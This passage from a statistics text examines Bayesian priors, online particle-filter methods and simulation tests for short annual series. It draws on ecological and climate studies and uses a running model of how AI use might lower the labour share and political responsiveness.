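The 95% posterior interval for the effect of politics on the economy is 0.02 to 0.40, whereas the data alone give −0.48 to 1.48. Even if the best estimate from the data had been exactly zero, the posterior interval would still have narrowly excluded zero. A reader who saw only the posterior might therefore wrongly conclude that 40 years of data had shown politics to affect the economy.

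*Here's an idea for not getting tripped up with default priors* (2019), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests comparing each parameter's posterior and prior standard deviations. When the prior and likelihood are normal, one minus the squared ratio of posterior to prior standard deviation is the data's share of the posterior precision. Here the ratio is 0.98, so the share is 4%. Sampling error could hide this difference, since a chain equivalent to 1,000 independent draws estimates a standard deviation only to within about 2%.

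Varying the prior is a clearer check because it shows how the conclusion changes. The table keeps the prior mean and the data fixed.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% interval | Data's share of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.098 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.34 to 1.04 | 50% |
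| 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.45 | −0.44 to 1.32 | 80% |

Only the narrowest prior gives an interval that excludes zero. Shifting that prior's mean by 0.10 shifts the posterior mean by 0.096.

Comparing each parameter's posterior with its prior can miss information the data provide about combinations of parameters. If the likelihood has a ridge along which $\beta\gamma$ is constant, the posteriors of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ may each resemble their priors while the posterior of the product is much narrower than its prior. The analyst should therefore make the same comparison for the product and for easily interpreted quantities, such as the time a deviation takes to double.

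These checks take little effort, but many analysts seem to skip them. *The Prior* (2017), another post on Gelman's blog, says that most explanations of Bayesian statistics put the prior first, but that it gets the least checking in most applications.

### The dispute over priors

Ridges are also central to an objection from the researchers who developed iterated filtering. *Simulation-based Inference for Epidemiological Dynamics*, a course adapted from teaching materials by King and Ionides, calls the need to specify prior beliefs both the strength and the weakness of Bayesian methods. It questions whether independent priors, built from expert opinion on one parameter at a time, are appropriate when the likelihood has curved ridges.

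In the running example, an expert might consider $\beta = 1$ possible and, asked separately, $\gamma = 1$ possible too. With $\rho = 0.1$, both together imply that a deviation doubles every five years, which the same expert might reject because the labour share and democracy scores have rarely moved that fast. Independent priors can't exclude the combination while allowing each value. *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization* notes that such priors are common practice, although every update with the likelihood makes the parameters dependent. Someone whose opinion already reflects past data would therefore seldom hold independent beliefs about them.

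Flat priors don't solve the problem, because they look neutral but favour a slow spiral. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ each have a flat prior from 0 to 1, their product has a 60% chance of being below 0.25, the value used in the running example. A flat prior on the product would make that chance 25%. Along a ridge, where the likelihood is constant, the prior alone determines which combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ look most probable.

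Bayesians accept much of this. *Problematic Posteriors*, a guide for users of the Bayesian program Stan, warns that poorly identified parameters create ridges in the posterior that badly disrupt sampling. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue that a prior makes sense only in the context of the whole analysis, including the model's predictions. On this view, the expert should simulate data from the prior, notice the implausibly fast spirals, and revise the prior before fitting.

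They argue for priors on the grounds that when the data are weak, outside knowledge has to enter somewhere. Gelman (2022), in *Declining exponentials*, uses sums of decaying curves as an example of a simple-looking model that is surprisingly hard to estimate, and shows that modest prior information can stabilise a fit that otherwise fails. Analysts who avoid priors also rely on outside knowledge. When King and colleagues fixed the infectious period in Consett at 3.5 days, they in effect gave it a prior with zero width. A prior centred on 3.5 days with a realistic standard deviation would have expressed the same knowledge and allowed for the possibility that it was wrong.

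That reply is persuasive about fixed parameters, but it doesn't justify reporting only a posterior. A flat profile likelihood shows that the data can't determine $\beta$, whereas a posterior has a definite width even when that width comes from the prior. With 40 yearly figures, it is safest to publish the prior, posterior and profile together, and to put the prior on something an expert can judge, such as the doubling time, instead of on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately.

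The choice of prior matters most for the effect of AI. Even under ideal conditions, the data measure AI's yearly effect on the labour share with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Suppose one researcher expects no effect and another expects a loss of one point a year, each with a prior standard deviation of 0.25 points. After fitting the same model to the same data, their estimates will still differ by almost 0.9 points.

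## Updating the estimates as each new year arrives

Each year adds one labour-share figure and one democracy score. In principle, a Bayesian update takes a single multiplication, because the posterior after $n$ years is last year's posterior times the likelihood term for the new figures:

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:n}) \propto p(\theta \mid y_{1:n-1})\, f(y_n \mid y_{1:n-1};\theta).$$

A particle filter updates its estimate of the hidden state as each new year's data arrive, without going back to earlier years. In 1998, Kitagawa proposed giving each particle its own parameter values so that the same filter could estimate the parameters too.

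### How resampling uses up the parameter values

The obstacle is parameter depletion, which occurs because resampling can copy or drop fixed parameter values but cannot create new ones. Erol, Li and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Extended Parameter Filter* that only one set of values eventually remains, and that it is very unlikely to be the right one.

By a rough calculation, the running example with 5,000 particles has only about ten starting values that still have descendants after a typical 40 years. In any year, two particles picked at random are copies of the same parent with a probability of about one divided by the effective sample size. These probabilities add up to about 0.2 over the 40 years. By a standard result from population genetics, the number of surviving starting values is about two divided by that sum. Ten times as many particles would leave about a hundred values,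 still very few for ten unknowns.

This problem is worst for $\alpha$, the effect of AI. Until 2023 the index $A$ is close to zero, so the data can't favour one value of $\alpha$ over another. Resampling still discards particles, and their values of $\alpha$ are lost with them. By the time the first informative change arrives, only about ten values are left, and they have survived by luck or because of the other parameters they were paired with.

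### Adding noise to the parameters

The simplest remedy is to add small random steps to the parameters each year, as iterated filtering does, but an online filter makes only one pass through the data.

Over 40 years, steps of 0.02 add up to a standard deviation of about 0.13. That is harmless for a coupling with a standard error of 0.5, but not for the process noise $\sigma_x$. Forty exactly measured yearly changes would determine $\log \sigma_x$ to within about 0.11, so the artificial noise would exceed the uncertainty left by the data.

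Constant noise also limits how precisely the filter can estimate $\alpha$. If $A$ stays at 0.41 and everything else is known, each new year's data give an estimate of $\alpha$ with a standard error of about 0.09. If $\alpha$ is fixed, the combined error falls to 0.04 after five such years and 0.03 after ten. With yearly steps of 0.02, it never falls below 0.04, because at that level the noise adds as much uncertainty each year as the new data remove.

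*When Artificial Parameter Evolution Gets Real* (Arnold, 2022) uses the same random walk to track parameters that really do change over time, such as the seasonal transmission rate of a disease. One version of the method also estimates the size of the steps. This could suit $\alpha$ if the effect of AI use changes over time. But the random walk would then be part of the model, and two informative changes are too few to estimate its step size.

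### The Liu–West filter

Adding noise makes the parameter values spread out a little more each year. Liu and West (2001), in *Combined Parameter and State Estimation in Simulation-Based Filtering*, prevent this by first pulling every particle's values towards the average. If $\bar\theta$ and $V$ are the current mean and variance of the parameter values, particle $i$ moves to

$$\theta_i' = a\,\theta_i + (1-a)\,\bar\theta + h\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, V),$$

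$$a = \frac{3d-1}{2d}, \qquad h^2 = 1 - a^2.$$

The analyst chooses the discount factor $d$, usually between 0.95 and 0.99. With $d = 0.95$, the shrinkage $a$ is 0.974 and $h$ is 0.23. The mean does not change, and neither does the variance, since $a^2V + h^2V = V$.

The shape of the distribution does change, because each move multiplies its skewness by $a^3$. A skewed prior for $\alpha$ would lose 95% of its skewness in the 37 years before any data provide information about $\alpha$. A curved ridge in $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would gradually become an ellipse, which includes combinations that the data had ruled out. Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025) also warn that results can be sensitive to the tuning, in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*.

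Crucifix and Rougier (2009), in *On the use of simple dynamical systems for climate predictions*, used this filter to predict the next ice age. Their model has three hidden states (ice volume, atmospheric carbon dioxide and deep-ocean temperature) and responds to changes in the Earth's orbit. They ran 50,000 particles on ice-core measurements of carbon dioxide from 400,000 to 126,000 years ago, then compared the model's forecasts with the later record. The forecasts captured the large growth of ice around 70,000 years ago but did poorly on carbon dioxide around 90,000 years ago. With data up to 8,000 years ago, the model predicted that ice sheets would start to grow again in 40,000 to 50,000 years, ignoring human influence.

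In *How to cope with climate's complexity?*, an account of the same project at an earlier stage, Crucifix ran the filter with 10,000 particles and $d = 0.95$. He found that the filter's disturbance of the parameters "dominates any reasonable amount of stochastic error" (the model's own process noise), so he left process noise out of that run. The particles' paths then varied mainly because the filter kept changing parameters that were supposed to be fixed. The 2009 study put process noise back in.

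Crucifix (2011), in *How can a glacial inception be predicted?*, reports that later tests led the two researchers to "tone down [their] enthusiasm". Some of the models that the filter selected no longer produced ice ages. This is probably because the filter corrects states and parameters at every observation, so a set of values can score well over short steps without having to generate the whole history.

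The disturbance would be milder in the running example. If $\beta$ has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 and $P$ is 0.1 below its early average, the yearly disturbance of $\beta$ moves $x$ by about a third as much as the process noise does. But the failure concerned long-run behaviour, which is also what the disempowerment thesis is about. A filter that follows each year's labour share closely could still settle on couplings that wrongly predict whether losses reinforce each other or die out.

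### Noise that shrinks as the series grows

Chen and colleagues designed their self-organising models, with slowly shrinking parameter noise, for online use as well as for maximisation. In online use, the mean of the parameter distribution converges to the best-fitting value as the series grows without limit, even if the model is wrong. They expect slow shrinkage to reduce precision somewhat, so they designed another version that moves the parameters only at certain times, determined as it runs. In their experiments, this version needed less computation and was more accurate.

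The proof requires data that are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, or that repeat a seasonal pattern, and it requires model equations that stay the same from one period to the next. Iterated filtering meets these conditions by repeating the same 40 years. A live series from a society in transition breaks both. The labour share has been falling for decades, and $A$ rises from almost zero. Chen and colleagues note that transforming the data can sometimes restore stationarity. Yearly changes in the labour share may have been roughly stationary before AI, but the thesis is that AI alters how the share changes from year to year.

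The schedule also shrinks the steps for $\alpha$ too early. If the steps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, they are down to a sixth of their first size by year 38, just when the data begin to contain information about AI. The analyst could restart the noise for $\alpha$ in 2023, but a guarantee for infinitely long series is of little use for the three years that follow.

### SMC²

SMC² avoids artificial noise altogether. Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011), in *SMC²*, run a particle filter over parameter values in which every value has its own particle filter for the hidden states. For $M$ sets of parameter values and $J$ state particles each, the steps are:

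1. Draw $M$ parameter sets from the prior and start a filter with $J$ particles for each.
2. When a new figure arrives, advance every filter by one year. Its average weight estimates how well that parameter set predicted the figure.
3. Multiply each set's weight by this estimate and normalise the weights.
4. Compute the effective sample size of the parameter sets. If it is above a threshold, usually $M/2$, wait for the next year.
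5. Otherwise, resample the sets together with their filters. Then refresh each set with one or more particle MCMC steps, which run a new filter from the first year to the present for every proposed value.

The refresh uses particle MCMC, which creates new parameter values while leaving the posterior unchanged. The method also estimates the predictive density of each new figure by averaging the estimates from step 2 with the weights from before the update. *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) notes that this takes almost no extra computation, whereas ordinary particle MCMC has to start again when an observation arrives.

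Carson, Crucifix and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Bayesian model selection for the glacial-interglacial cycle* to compare three models of the ice ages, with up to 16 parameters, on 363 measurements from an ocean sediment core. They used 1,000 parameter sets with 1,000 particles each. A plain version failed because nearly all the weight fell on a few particles, so they guided the particles towards the next measurement. The analysis then took three to four days on one processor core, or three to four hours on a graphics processor. They found that a single record could distinguish between the models, which many climate scientists had doubted.

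Most of the computation goes into the refresh. For the running example with 1,000 parameter sets and 4,300 particles each, a routine update simulates 4.3 million yearly steps. A refresh with ten particle MCMC steps per set, the number Carson and colleagues used, simulates about 1.8 billion. One new year would typically leave the effective sample size only a little above half of $M$, so a refresh would be due every year or two. Golightly and colleagues list substitutes that need less computation, such as computing the likelihood over only the most recent part of the series, but these are less accurate.

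### Refitting once a year

The approximations that make online methods fast are seldom worthwhile for annual data. Online methods suit a radar, which has to update its estimate before the next signal arrives. A model of the labour share has a year between observations, and refitting the two-state model on a grid takes less than six hours. The refit involves no artificial noise, shrinkage or assumption of stationarity.

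Refitting also lets the analyst correct a mistake in the model, recompute the profile likelihoods and check again for several peaks. But the prior must be the original one. An analyst who takes last year's posterior as the prior and refits the whole series counts the earlier years twice, which makes the intervals almost 30% too narrow.

SMC² is still useful for testing how well the model would have predicted each past year from the data before it. A single run gives all 40 predictions, while separate refits on a grid would take four or five days on one core. SMC² is also useful when the simulator is slow. If an agent-based model needed one second per simulated year, 500 cores could do the routine update in under three hours and a refresh in about six weeks, while a new particle MCMC chain would take more than a year.

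Economists face a similar choice with large macroeconomic models. In *Online Estimation of DSGE Models*, Cai, Del Negro and colleagues (2020) re-estimate such a model as new data arrive, adding the data in stages instead of starting over, and report that this saves running time.

### Reporting an update

A useful report gives last year's posterior, the probability it assigned to the new figure, and the new posterior. The probability shows whether the new figure was unlikely under the model, which may not be clear from the two posteriors alone.

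Consider AI's average yearly effect on the labour share, with the same simplifications as before: exact measurements, random yearly changes of 0.9 points, all other parameters known and a flat prior. Suppose the share fell by an average of 0.5 points in the two informative years, reliance on AI then stays constant, and the share falls by 1.5 points in 2026.

| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
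| Posterior with data to 2025 | Loss of 0.5 points a year, 95% interval −0.7 to 1.7 |
| Prediction for 2026 | Loss of 0.5 points, standard deviation 1.1 |
| Probability of a loss of 1.5 points or more | 18% |
| Posterior with data to 2026 | Loss of 0.8 points a year, 95% interval −0.2 to 1.9 |

The prediction has to allow for uncertainty about the parameters as well as process noise. Using only the best estimate would give a standard deviation of 0.9 and a probability of 13%, so the new observation would look more surprising than it should.

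In the early ice-age run, Crucifix plotted a probability of this kind for every observation and treated repeated values below 0.05 or above 0.95 as evidence against the model. For each indicator, a correct model produces such a value about once in ten years, so a single one is weak evidence. It would produce four or more in ten years only about 1% of the time. Spotting even a badly wrong model this way could therefore take a decade. The analyst should also publish the prediction before the new figure comes out, because a model can easily be adjusted afterwards until the figure looks unsurprising.

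### When past figures change

The multiplication at the start of this section assumes that the old data stay the same, but official statistics get revised. The labour-share release of November 2026 changed figures back to 2021, which covers every year in which AI could have had an effect. Last year's posterior and the filter's particles were both computed from the old figures, so after a revision the filter has to be rerun from at least the first changed year. Refitting everything is simplest.

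Suppose the release that brings the 2026 figure also lowers the 2025 figure by 0.4 points, and the fall of 1.5 points is measured from the revised level. After a rerun, the average loss up to 2025 is 0.7 points a year, and the probability of a fall at least as large as the one in 2026 is 23%. An analyst who kept the old particles would compare the new figure with an outdated 2025 level. The fall would appear to be 1.9 points, with a probability of only 10%, and part of the surprise would come from the revision.

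Revisions can also change a study's conclusions. Carson and colleagues analysed their sediment core using two published sets of dates for the same measurements. The two sets led to different conclusions about how much the Earth's orbit matters for ice ages, although the dates differed by no more than their known uncertainty.

Refitting the old years with the revised figures before adding the new year shows how much of the change in $\alpha$ came from new evidence and how much from corrections to earlier data. This is only possible if the analyst saves a copy of every data release, because statistical agencies often overwrite earlier figures.

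## Testing whether the series is long enough

Even with a correct model, an accurate filter and a thorough search, the estimates can be useless if the series is too short. An analyst can check for this before fitting the real data by simulating series of the same length from known parameters and trying to recover those parameters. Ecologists know this problem well because they often fit state-space models to annual animal counts, and many of their series are about as long as the running example's.

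### A three-parameter model that often fails

In *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) tested one of the simplest state-space models. The hidden state $x_n$ is $\phi x_{n-1}$ plus normal process noise, and each observation is the state plus normal measurement noise. The unknowns are the persistence $\phi$ and the standard deviations of the two noises. They set $\phi$ to 0.7 and the measurement noise to 0.1, and tried seven levels of process noise from 0.01 to 1. At each level they simulated 200 series of 100 observations and fitted the model to each series.

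They then reconstructed the hidden states twice, once with the estimated parameters and once with the true ones. In 29.6% of the 1,400 series, the typical error in the states was at least 50% larger with the estimated parameters. Most of the failures occurred when the measurement noise was larger than the process noise. The fit often estimated the measurement noise to be close to zero, so it treated errors in the data as real changes in the state.

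The likelihood of a linear model with normal noise has no Monte Carlo error, so more particles would not have helped. In a few of the worst cases, Auger-Méthé and colleagues found likelihood profiles that were flat in places or had two peaks. When they gave the program the true states, the profiles had a single peak and most intervals contained the true values.

A short calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. Let $V = \sigma_p^2/(1-\phi^2)$ be the long-run variance of the state. The correlation between figures $k$ steps apart is

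$$r_k = \phi^k\,\frac{V}{V + \sigma_m^2},$$

so the persistence equals $r_2/r_1$. If the process noise is a fifth of the measurement noise and $\phi = 0.7$, then $r_1$ is about 0.05 and $r_2$ about 0.036. With 100 observations, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. The analyst is then dividing one number that is indistinguishable from zero by another. With 500 observations the standard error is 0.045, still about as large as the correlations themselves.

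Auger-Méthé and colleagues repeated their simulation study with 500 observations. The estimates improved, but many were still poor when the measurement noise was at least five times the process noise. Few annual series are close to that long. Auger-Méthé and colleagues note that earlier simulation studies of wildlife counts used 30 to 100 time steps, and that one of them described even 100 as unrealistic.

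Fixing the measurement noise at its true value worked better than lengthening the series. It cut the share of bad reconstructions from 29.6% to 5.0%, although some profiles stayed flat. Bayesian estimation with vague priors mainly hid the problem. Most posteriors had one peak, and no estimates piled up at zero, but the estimates were often far from the true values.

The study began when Auger-Méthé and colleagues tried to separate polar bears' own movement from the drift of the sea ice, using satellite collars and error-prone drift data. They had about a year of daily positions for each of 15 bears. For three bears, the model estimated almost no error in the drift data, although all 15 had used overlapping areas of ice. The model therefore treated drift errors as walking, which made these three bears appear to be among the most energetic. Comparing them with the other bears exposed the mistake,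 but an analyst with data from only one country can't make such a comparison.

Dennis (2006) describes the same trouble in a model of population growth. The likelihood can have several peaks, and the highest one doesn't always give the right answer. Typically, one peak corresponds to no process noise and another to no measurement noise. Dennis and co-workers suggested discarding solutions with a noise variance near zero, even when one of them has the highest likelihood. This advice is awkward to follow with iterated filtering, which searches for the highest peak.

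None of this justifies leaving out measurement noise. Doing so amounts to assuming one of the bad solutions from the start. Lebreton and Gimenez, in *Detecting and Estimating Density Dependence in Wildlife Populations*, conclude that ecologists should abandon methods that ignore the uncertainty in counts, and recommend simple state-space models.

The labour share is probably one of the easier cases. By the rough figures used so far, its process noise is three times its measurement noise and its persistence is close to 1. Both reduced the problems in the simulations. A democracy score may be harder, because in a stable country the experts' errors could easily exceed a year's real change. The running example has only eight figures for each unknown, whereas the simulations had 33.

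### Density dependence in annual counts

Much of the ecological work on short series concerns density dependence, the tendency of a population to grow more slowly when it is large. Density dependence pulls the population back towards a typical size, as the recovery rate $\rho$ pulls politics back in the running example. Strong density dependence corresponds to a persistence near zero.

Knape (2008) shows in *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* that if both noise variances are unknown, even unlimited data cannot determine the strength of density dependence for some parameter values. One such case in the formula above is $\phi = 0$. The state then does not depend on its past values, so both correlations are zero and process noise looks identical to measurement noise. Knape also found that stronger density dependence is harder to estimate. The identifiability problem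 disappears if the measurement variance is known.

Studies have disagreed for decades about density dependence in real populations. Brook and Bradshaw (2006) compared population models on long-term counts of 1,198 species and called density dependence pervasive, with median support of 75% to 92%. Later analyses that allowed for measurement noise gave this conclusion less support. If one year's count is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a population returning to its usual size.

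*Fitting complex population models by combining particle filters* (Knape and de Valpine, 2011) used particle Metropolis–Hastings to compare three models of red kangaroo counts in New South Wales. The models were density-dependent growth, exponential growth and a random walk, all with measurement noise. The random walk ranked best, and density dependence had little support. But model comparison on a short, noisy series tends to favour the simplest model, so the result is weak evidence that nothing limits the number of kangaroos.

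Particle MCMC also worked well in a study with simulated data, but the data again limited what it could estimate. Peters, Hosack and Hayes (2010), in *Ecological non-linear state space model selection*, simulated 50 observations from a nonlinear population model with similar amounts of process and measurement noise. The method tracked the hidden population accurately, but two of the parameters that control growth had a posterior correlation of 0.99, so the data determined little more than a combination of the two. Polansky, De Valpine and colleagues, in *Likelihood ridges and multimodality in population growth rate models*, show that such ridges, along which different parameter values fit almost equally well, can arise even without measurement noise.

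More recently, Johnson (2024), in *Weak signals, strong debates*, fitted 26 models to each of 1,020 annual series. The median series had 38 observations, about as many as the running example. The models differed in how many past years affected the present one and in whether they included a trend, measurement noise or other features. Johnson examined how strongly each population returns towards its usual size over one year and how fast a disturbance fades in the long run.

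| Share of populations | One-year return, across models | Long-run return, across models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% to 40% | 1% to 45% |
| Weak | 12% to 25% | about 12% to 50% |

"Strong" means that a disturbance halves within about a year, and "weak" means that halving takes more than about six years. The models give roughly similar results for one year ahead but very different results for the long run. Most differences in fit between the models were too small to be significant, so the data can rarely be used to choose between them. The long-run differences remained when Johnson used only series of 60 years or more.

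Johnson goes further and argues that, in general, a single series will never give a precise estimate of long-run stability. The argument rests partly on the fact that economists have published nearly 2,000 studies related to whether shocks to GDP are permanent, without reaching a consensus. Past failure is weak evidence that something is impossible, and a model with two linked series has more information than a model with one. The comparison of models is a stronger argument.

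It applies to the running example because the disempowerment thesis is about the long run. With the values used earlier, a deviation grows by 5.8% a year and is more than five times as large after 30 years, while with $\beta = 0$ it doesn't grow. Yet if $P$ is 0.03 below its early average, the two versions differ by only about 0.3 points in next year's labour share, well within a year's random variation. The example's first equation also has no term that restores economic influence, so using it assumes an answer to the question that economists have failed to settle for GDP.

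### The simulate-and-refit test

The ecological studies show what can go wrong, but the results for polar bears or kangaroos don't carry over directly to another model. The analyst has to run the test on the model at hand:

1. Fix the features of the real data: 40 years, two indicators, the actual record of $A$ and any missing years.
2. Choose plausible parameters, such as $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Then make null versions, each with one of the effects set to zero.
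3. Simulate 200 data sets from every version.
4. Refit the model to each data set with exactly the procedure planned for the real data, including the starting points, the priors and the choice of early averages for $E_0$, $P_0$ and $z_0$.
5. Compare the estimates and intervals with the values that generated the data.

These simulations test whether an interval would be useful, while the parametric bootstrap uses similar simulations to correct one. The table lists what to record for each parameter.

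| Record | Calculation | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average estimate minus the true value | Small compared with the spread of the estimates |
| Coverage | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true value | 92% to 98% |
| Flat profiles | Share of profiles that never drop by 1.92 on at least one side | Rare |
| False detections | Share of null data sets whose interval excludes zero | 2% to 8% |
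| True detections | Share of plausible data sets whose interval excludes zero | 80% or more, by convention |

The ranges for coverage and false detections allow for random error, since 200 simulations give each percentage a standard error of about 1.5 points. A bad result in the first four rows can mean that the method needs a change, such as a different cutoff. If only the last row is bad, the method works but the data contain too little information.

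The null versions are easy to skip, but they can be the most revealing. Suppose the true recovery rate $\rho$ is zero, so that political responsiveness is a random walk, and that $\gamma$ is also zero and the measurements are exact. If the analyst estimates the level politics returns to from the same 40 years, a standard result from econometrics implies that a nominal 95% interval will falsely show recovery about 30% of the time. If the analyst knows the level in advance, the rate is about 5%. Setting the level to an average from the early years gives a rate somewhere in between, which is why the analyst has to repeat that choice in step 4 as well.

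The two-state model is fast enough for this test. Computing a 20-point profile for each of 200 data sets, with one 100-second fit per point, takes about two hours on 50 processor cores. Users of a slow agent-based simulator may have to start with fewer data sets.

Thibaut and Connolly (2013) applied the idea to wildlife counts. They fitted a common population model to a large database of real series and to simulated series in which they knew the strength of density dependence.

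Simulating and fitting with the same model still gives too favourable a picture. The analyst should also simulate from rival models and fit the running example to the results. One rival could include the recovery term for economic influence, set strong enough to stop the spiral. Any fit that estimates both couplings as positive is then a false detection, because the simulated society has no spiral. Another could let democracy experts repeat their errors from year to year. If false detections rise sharply under either rival, the conclusion depends on an assumption that 40 years of data can hardly check.

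### The effect of AI by 2027 and 2031

For $\alpha$, simple arithmetic gives the best result that any simulation could show. Suppose that the measurements are exact and that the analyst knows every other parameter. After subtracting the political term, each yearly change in $x$ is $-\alpha A$ plus process noise, and the estimate of $\alpha$ has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(\alpha) = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sum_t A(t)^2}}.$$

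Earlier calculations kept AI use constant after 2022. A rising path is more realistic, so let $A$ be 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in 2023 to 2026, with $\sigma_x = 0.03$. The squares of $A$ add up to 0.1425, so the standard error is $0.03/\sqrt{0.1425}$, or about 0.08. Since $A$ affects the following year, reaching this standard error requires labour-share figures up to 2027.

An effect of $\alpha = 0.05$ would be substantial. At $A = 0.30$ it would lower the labour share by almost 0.4 points a year, about as fast as the share has fallen since 2000. But 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of $\alpha$. The next table extends the path of $A$, which rises by 0.1 a year to 0.7 in 2030.

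| Last labour-share figure | Last $A$ that counts | Standard error of $\alpha$ | Chance of detecting $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 5% |
| 2027 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 10% |
| 2029 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 24% |
| 2031 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 51% |

Even when there is no effect, a test has a 5% chance of finding one. By 2031 the chance of detecting the effect is about 50%, and by then AI would have lowered the labour share by about 3.5 points. The last two years supply 60% of the information because the square of $A$ grows quickly. Waiting therefore makes detection much more likely, but much of the loss would happen first.

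An early detection would also be misleading. With data to 2027, an estimate's interval excludes zero only if the estimate is at least 0.16 in size, three times the true effect. About one in 20 such detections would have the wrong sign. Publishing only the significant results would greatly overstate how fast AI was reducing the labour share.

These are best cases. Something else, such as a change in trade policy, could plausibly also have begun to push the labour share up or down after 2022 at a constant but unknown rate. The analyst would then have to separate a constant push from a rising one, which would make the estimates much less precise. The standard error would be 0.16 in 2027 and 0.048 in 2031, roughly double the best case for 2031.

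### Couplings and shared trends

There are 40 years of data for estimating the coupling $\beta$, but political responsiveness has changed little in many countries, and the changes that did occur coincided with others, including weaker unions and globalisation. Trends that rise and fall together are collinear, and no regression can determine which of them caused the result.

Let $s_P$ be the standard deviation of $P$ over $n$ years, and let $R^2$ be the share of its variation that the other trends could reproduce. Only the remainder helps to estimate $\beta$:

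$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta) = \frac{\sigma_x}{s_P\sqrt{n\,(1-R^2)}}.$$

With $\sigma_x = 0.03$, $s_P = 0.03$, $n = 40$ and $R^2 = 0.9$, the standard error of $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. That equals the assumed value of $\beta$, so the chance of detecting it is about 17%. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 310 years of similar data. The coupling $\gamma$ is no easier to estimate. Its standard error is about 1.1 if the labour share falls steadily by nine points, 90% of that movement overlaps with other trends, and politics has process noise of 0.9 points a year.

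The running example contains no other trends, so its standard error for $\beta$ would be only 0.16. That figure depends on the assumption that politics caused whatever moved along with it. Adding a trend as a precaution would make the interval three times as wide, but the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty in $\beta$.

Suppose the estimate is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.5, and that $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$ are known. A deviation then doubles every six years at the top of the interval and halves roughly every 15 years at the bottom. The data would thus be compatible with both a rapid spiral and a society that corrects itself.

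Measurement noise makes the problem worse because it affects the part of $P$ that carries the information. After removing the shared 90%, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of only 0.0095. Errors of 0.01 in the democracy score would hardly show on a graph, but they are about as large as this remaining variation and would make an ordinary regression underestimate $\beta$ by about half. A state-space model with the right value for the measurement noise can correct this bias on average, but its interval will be wider.

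### Changed couplings and uncrossed thresholds

All this assumes that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have been constant for 40 years and will remain so. Estimates from data that predate AI apply to the future only if AI leaves the couplings unchanged, but the disempowerment thesis implies that AI will change them by ending governments' need for citizens' work and taxes. A nine-point fall in the labour share could have little effect on politics in a society that still needed nearly all its workers, while a further nine-point fall might have a larger effect if AI could do the work. A historical $\gamma$ near zero would therefore be weak evidence against the thesis.

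The analyst can let the couplings change in 2023, but then the earlier decades no longer help estimate the new values. Four yearly changes give the new $\beta$ a standard error of 0.5 even if no other trend overlaps with politics, and 1.6 with the 90% overlap, so the analyst would not notice if a coupling doubled from 0.5 to 1.0.

Thresholds are a more extreme case. Suppose the second equation, which describes how politics responds to economic influence, gains a term $\delta\,(E - E^*)$ when $E$ is below some level $E^*$. If $E$ has always been above $E^*$, the term is zero in every year, and neither $\delta$ nor $E^*$ affects the likelihood. The US labour share has not fallen below about 53%, so a threshold at 50%, a threshold at 40% and no threshold would all fit equally well. The profile likelihood for $E^*$ would be flat below about 53%.

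More years of data at today's levels or better measurements would not change this. The data become informative only after a crossing, when a warning is no longer much use. Until then, any forecast for low values of $E$ depends on the shape the analyst chose for the equations. The running example uses S-shaped curves, which nobody has checked at those levels.

Ecologists face the same problem with the Allee effect, in which a small population does badly because, for example, its members struggle to find mates. In the strong form, a population that falls below a threshold tends to die out. Peters and colleagues compared several models, including ones with weak and strong Allee effects, and found that measurement noise greatly reduced their ability to identify these models. They warn that a single best-fitting model can mislead when used to predict beyond the observed range.

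### Large effects and current states

A short series can still rule out large effects. Suppose AI lowered the labour share by two points a year once $A$ reached 0.30. Then $\alpha$ would be about 0.27, which is more than three standard errors with data to 2027, and under the same ideal conditions the analyst would detect the effect 92% of the time. An interval well below 0.27 would count against the most alarming forecasts, but it would provide little evidence about the slow decline that the thesis mainly describes.

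Following the hidden states is also easier than estimating the parameters, because each new figure corrects last year's error. How much the model improves on the published figures depends on the noise. For the labour share, with 0.9 points of process noise and 0.3 points of measurement noise, a filter with the right noise levels has a typical error of 0.29 points, compared with 0.30 for the published figure alone, so the filter is hardly worth running for this purpose.

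The filter helps more when the democracy score is noisier. If the score has an error of two points and responsiveness changes by 0.9 points a year, the filter reduces the error to about 1.2 points. A wrong coupling adds only limited error. If the model misses a steady decline of 0.3 points a year, the lag in its estimate of $P$ grows to about half a point and then levels off.

Wrong noise levels do more damage. If the fit puts the measurement noise at zero, the filter repeats the published score, and the error goes back up to two points, two-thirds more than necessary. Auger-Méthé and colleagues found this kind of failure in 29.6% of their series. The opposite mistake, putting the process noise near zero, is more dangerous for anyone watching for disempowerment, because the filter then treats a real fall in responsiveness as a run of errors by the experts and its estimate hardly moves.

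## Adding information from other countries, measurements and priors

With 40 annual figures from one country, the standard error of the coupling $\beta$ is about 0.50 when other trends overlap with politics, as large as the effect. The analyst can narrow the interval for $\beta$ by adding information from other countries, knowledge about the measurements, or earlier history. Each addition requires another assumption, and some of these assumptions are harder to check than the estimate they improve.

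### Shared and country-specific parameters

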